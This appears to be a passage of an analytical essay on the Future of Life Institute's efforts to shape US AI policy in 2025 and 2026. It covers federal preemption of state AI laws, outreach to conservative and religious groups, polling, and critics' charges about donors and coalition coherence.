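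The form went further than the advertisement and interviews of June because it gave supporters a way to act while the bill's text could still change. It is again hard to say whether this made a difference. On 2 December, Republican leaders confirmed that the moratorium would not be in the bill "despite intense pressure from the White House", according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). The final text, released five days later, did not include it.

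### The December order

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December. A draft had leaked on 20 November, and the White House had apparently put it aside while Congress considered the NDAA, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025).

In the order, Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department would identify the laws that deserved scrutiny. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025), the Federal Communications Commission would also consider a national disclosure standard that displaced conflicting state rules, and the FTC would explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws would lose access to part of their federal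 broadband money, the same kind of pressure Cruz had tried in June.

The order did not repeal any state law, because a president can instruct federal agencies but can't cancel a state statute. The task force would have to persuade judges, one law at a time, that each statute conflicted with existing federal law or the Constitution. FLI shared this view. Speaking for FLI in *Statement*, Jones (2026) called the order an attempted "end-run around Congress" that was "fairly weak" without legislation. Even a weak legal threat can discourage state legislators, though, especially those who have to find money for a lawsuit or for rural broadband.

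### Preemption in 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House proposed a framework asking Congress to replace state rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Kleinman called it "another handout to Big Tech" and accused Sacks of trying to block child-safety legislation even in conservative Utah. But he objected specifically to preemption "without meaningful guardrails", which leaves room for a bargain if the federal rules are strong enough.

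Colorado weakened its AI Act, the best-known state AI law, without Congress requiring it to. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act, and the state replaced it before any court had ruled. The new version, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, relies on notices to consumers and drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already delayed the act before the lawsuits, so they may not have been the main reason the state replaced it. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted, but EPIC replied that the agency has no such power.

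The leading proposal in Congress is now bipartisan. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. They introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it would bar states from putting new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce their general laws. The bill is far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, and it would replace the state duties with federal ones.

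Even so, some AI safety advocates and Democrats disliked the preemption clause, and in mid-September no AI bill had enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Thune, Van Beek's former boss, was working on a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but doubted that it would gain support. Trump was dismissing the warnings about AI as a "hoax".

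The midterm elections have since changed the bargaining. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would set a minimum and allow stricter state laws. For example, if Congress required companies to report serious AI incidents within ten days, a state could still require reports within three days but could not allow thirty. It will not always be obvious which of two differently designed laws is stricter, so someone would have to decide.

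A federal minimum standard would satisfy much of what FLI has asked for since 2025, because states could keep passing their own laws while Congress added federal rules. It would do much less for companies that want a single set of rules. The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and any version that passes will need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

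## How far did its appeal to Republicans reach, and what do critics say?

The fight over the state-law moratorium showed how little Republicans agreed about AI. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf describes two camps inside Trump's coalition. One consists of technology investors and entrepreneurs such as Musk, Andreessen and Peter Thiel, with allies in Congress such as Cruz. The other is Trump's long-standing populist following, whose best-known figures include Bannon, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Georgia congresswoman. Greene voted for the House bill and later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. The camps had already clashed over visas for skilled foreign workers, which technology companies want and populists oppose.

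Some of the anger fell on Sacks. *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quotes Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who called Sacks a representative of Big Tech and "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Toscano wanted Trump to listen to religious Americans, workers and child-safety campaigners instead.

Religious conservatives objected on theological grounds. Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that the central issue on the right was "man's place in the cosmos", because God made people in his image and nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, called the attempt to build something greater than the human mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors".

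This objection suits FLI better than most populist complaints about AI because a believer who thinks people have no business making their own superior will oppose superintelligence itself. A parent who worries about a chatbot's advice to her son may be satisfied with a safer chatbot. Not all clergy went as far as opposing superintelligence, and a group of Christian ministers told the White House in May 2025 that they wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly" and did not want it to slow down.

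FLI was an odd suitor for the populists, since Musk, its early funder, belonged to the camp they were fighting.

### Contacts and polls in 2025

FLI's simplest approach was through conservative media. Van Beek gave an interview to the Washington Reporter, and Tegmark discussed superintelligence on Epoch TV, the video channel of The Epoch Times. He told viewers that people were "much closer" to building such systems than to controlling them, according to FLI's newsletter.

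FLI's work with faith leaders that year is harder to trace. Van Beek proposed a religious council in March. The same newsletter quoted the Logos & Sofia coalition, a working group of faith leaders that opposed the state-law moratorium, but FLI thanked the group along with governors and attorneys general and did not claim to have organised it.

Clearer evidence came on 22 October, when FLI released the Superintelligence Statement, signed by hundreds of public figures, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". They included Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, according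 to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Transformer, which also published Woolf's article, disclosed that FLI is a donor to its publisher. Within about a month, more than 120,000 people had signed, by FLI's count.

Bannon and Beck signed on to a broader ban than Van Beek proposed in March, without any talk of protecting the presidency, which suggests that FLI could have been more direct with at least some conservatives. But signing takes little commitment, none of the three men held office, and Bannon was already fighting the industry. Those in office were unmoved, and Kratsios had recently dismissed talk of "existential risk".

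FLI also argued that Republican voters were on its side. In October 2025, Kleinman wrote that 82 per cent of Republicans agreed "there should be limits on what AI is allowed to do". He named no pollster, date or sample size, and the wording is so mild that someone who only wanted to ban AI-generated images of child abuse could agree with it. Another poll, released with the Statement, found that 30 per cent of American adults wanted nobody ever to develop superhuman AI, and a further 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. Transformer gives no separate figures for Republicans.

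The best-documented poll came a few months later. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, weighted to match the 2024 electorate. Respondents chose between two visions of AI. In one, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, children and privacy are strongly protected, and companies are accountable for the harm they cause. In the other, AI moves fast, developers avoid "heavy rules", and what works is left to the market. Among Trump voters, 73 per cent chose the first and 14 per cent the second.

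The margin of error was 4.7 points for the whole sample and would be nearer seven for Trump voters, who made up about half of it. The 59-point gap is far larger than that. The wording is a bigger problem, because the first vision combines several popular aims and a voter who cared only about children would have chosen it. The survey also found that 69 per cent of respondents supported prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, while 9 per cent were opposed, but FLI's summary gives no percentage for Trump voters on this question. The poll is good evidence that Trump voters dislike lightly regulated AI, but much weaker evidence that they share FLI's central demand.

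### The campaign of 2026

FLI put far more money into its appeal in 2026. Its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, began on 9 February in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina and could cost up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). All five states were due to elect a senator in November, and Republicans held four of the seats. The maximum budget was about 22 times what FLI is estimated to have paid its lobbyists in 2025. The advertisements, which have little in common with the 2023 pause letter, praise the hands that built America and argue that a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong".

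In March, FLI and its allies published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. They wrote it over several workshops and finished it after a meeting in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. Its 33 principles include denying AI legal personhood, requiring labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and holding executives criminally liable for certain egregious harms for which they are responsible. Bannon, Beck and Moore endorsed it, along with Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the American Federation of Teachers, and Progressive Democrats of America. Toscano's Institute for Family Studies signed as an organisation, which is a stronger commitment than a commentator's signature.

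Five days later, the Future of Life Institute announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it to produce a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI. The main target was companion chatbots. This gave FLI a practical role in a Republican government, although the work had little to do with superintelligence.

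Van Beek made his most direct appeal to Trump on 18 May, when he and Bannon joined more than 60 signatories of a letter asking for an executive order to make safety testing compulsory before companies release their most powerful models. Humans First, a conservative campaign group, led the effort, and the other signatories included Toscano, Steinhauser and dozens of pastors and local activists, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The signatories compared the tests to existing controls on nuclear material and aircraft. Van Beek's own March 2025 submission had not included such tests. Four days after the letter, Fortune reported that technology billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an AI executive order.

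After the midterm elections, Kleinman said that "the pro-human movement is winning" in both "ruby red and navy blue states". In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), who write for an organisation that shares many of FLI's concerns, agree that advocates of regulation did well but consider it unclear how strongly AI affected the races for Congress. In one poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named corruption or the cost of living. Democrats also did well generally, which makes it hard to separate votes for AI rules from votes against Republicans.

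### Are the Republicans a cover for rich donors?

According to Fortune (2025), Sacks instead blamed the public's unease on "propaganda money" in November 2025, pointing out that 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The money he meant comes largely from effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about rogue AI. The comparison does not prove his point, because the two countries differ in many ways besides donor spending on advocacy.

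The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group, made a more detailed accusation in April 2026. Its paper *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of donors who have already deployed $5.9 billion and whose political giving has gone almost entirely to Democrats. The group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, includes FLI among the "front groups, captive think tanks, and fiscal sponsors" that he says disguise the donors' aims. The group also claims that the network hired half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). The Examiner does not say that FLI hired any of them.

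Van Beek would fit the description, as a Thune veteran at an organisation that had mostly hired from outside Republican politics. The donors fit much less well. Buzzetti names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, along with Reid Hoffman, Reed Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried, but not Buterin or Musk, FLI's best-known donors. Musk spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, added about $1.2 million to the research grants that Musk funded in 2015, but that is a tiny fraction of Buterin's gift.

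A looser version of the charge is more accurate. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* describes FLI as the creation of effective-altruist "luminaries", and some critics count Buterin and Tallinn among the movement's donors. But those ties don't mean FLI hired Van Beek for show. He wrote FLI's proposals to the White House and signed the letter to Trump in his own name.

The accusation is stronger against Humans First, the group behind that letter. It grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, with early funding from Open Philanthropy, and relaunched itself as a conservative organisation in April 2026. Its new leader, the Trump ally Amy Kremer, told the Examiner that she was "not for sale", and that the group was already independent when she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. FLI's opponents can now link it to Humans First because Van Beek signed the letter, but that doesn't show that the two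 groups share a donor.

Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that the Bull Moose Project, one of the critics, shares an address and has financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. Buzzetti wants "sunlight" on his opponents' money, but the Bull Moose Project is a 501(c)(4) non-profit, which does not have to disclose its donors. Pixel Envy places the group on the industry's side of the argument but gives no evidence that AI companies fund it.

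If money makes public opinion suspect, that criticism also applies to Sacks's allies in the industry, who fund their own campaign. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a $100 million political network aligned with Sacks's views on regulation, according to Fortune (2025). That is more than twelve times the most FLI planned to spend on Protect What's Human. A marketing agency working for the network's advocacy arm offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat.

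### Can so broad a coalition agree on a law?

Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, is more concerned with strategy than donors. He also disagrees with FLI's aim, and has called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. His 2025 essays do not discuss FLI by name, but much of what he wrote applies to it.

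In May 2025, Leicht warned in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that AI policy groups that suddenly adopted Republican language would look insincere to Republicans and partisan to Democrats. He suggested looking for examples in the submissions for the AI Action Plan. Van Beek's heading about protecting the presidency is open to that criticism. But Leicht also thought most such groups had nobody with the standing to speak to Republicans, whereas FLI had Van Beek. FLI also kept its allies on the left, which matters more now that Democrats are about to control Congress.

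Leicht's September essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, argues that people want AI regulation for very different reasons, including jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies. They can unite to stop something, and he credits popular opposition, led by figures such as Bannon and Blackburn, with defeating the moratorium on state AI laws. Useful safety policy is harder to rally people around, because its details have to change with the technology. He writes that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, which is almost exactly what FLI asked for in 2023, would have an unworkable demand today. His argument implies, though he doesn't put it this bluntly, that such a coalition can block bills more easily than it can write them.

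The documents FLI's allies have endorsed together mostly support him. The Superintelligence Statement leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and how governments would enforce the ban. The Declaration is more specific, and a legislator could turn its demand for bot labels into a bill fairly easily, but its harder clauses are less settled. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed it with a note that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". A vague agreement is most likely to break down over liability, because those rules decide who pays when AI causes harm.

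The coalition is more deeply divided over China. On 15 September 2026, FLI brought Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon together on stage at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating it at home, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence would have to decide what America should do if China carried on, and FLI's two most famous guests gave very different answers. Republican leaders were already using that disagreement. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had just argued that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026).

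The 18 May letter made a much more precise request, but its signatories came overwhelmingly from the right. Humans First had initially tried to organise both the left and the right, but gave up a month after a cross-party meeting in New York. "In theory, it was a great idea," Kremer told the Examiner, but the two sides "operate in completely different ways". Opposition remained easier to organise. Encode, which had endorsed the Declaration, promoted a petition urging Trahan not to cosponsor a bill that would ban state AI laws.

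Still, a coalition can back a bill that legislators draft, with each group supporting it for its own reasons. A child-safety law, for example, could win over both unions and evangelicals without settling any question about China. Leicht himself recommends narrow campaigns of this kind, and FLI's work in Florida resembles one. The difficulty for FLI is that such a law could pass without affecting the development of superintelligence.

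Leicht also expected a popular movement to drift towards grievances that are easier to campaign on. In his midterm statement explaining why voters were on FLI's side, Kleinman criticised AI companies for selling companions to children, replacing workers and forcing data centres on unwilling communities, but he did not mention superintelligence or loss of control, the danger that FLI considers the greatest. FLI has not abandoned those subjects. Later that November it publicly condemned Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can improve itself.
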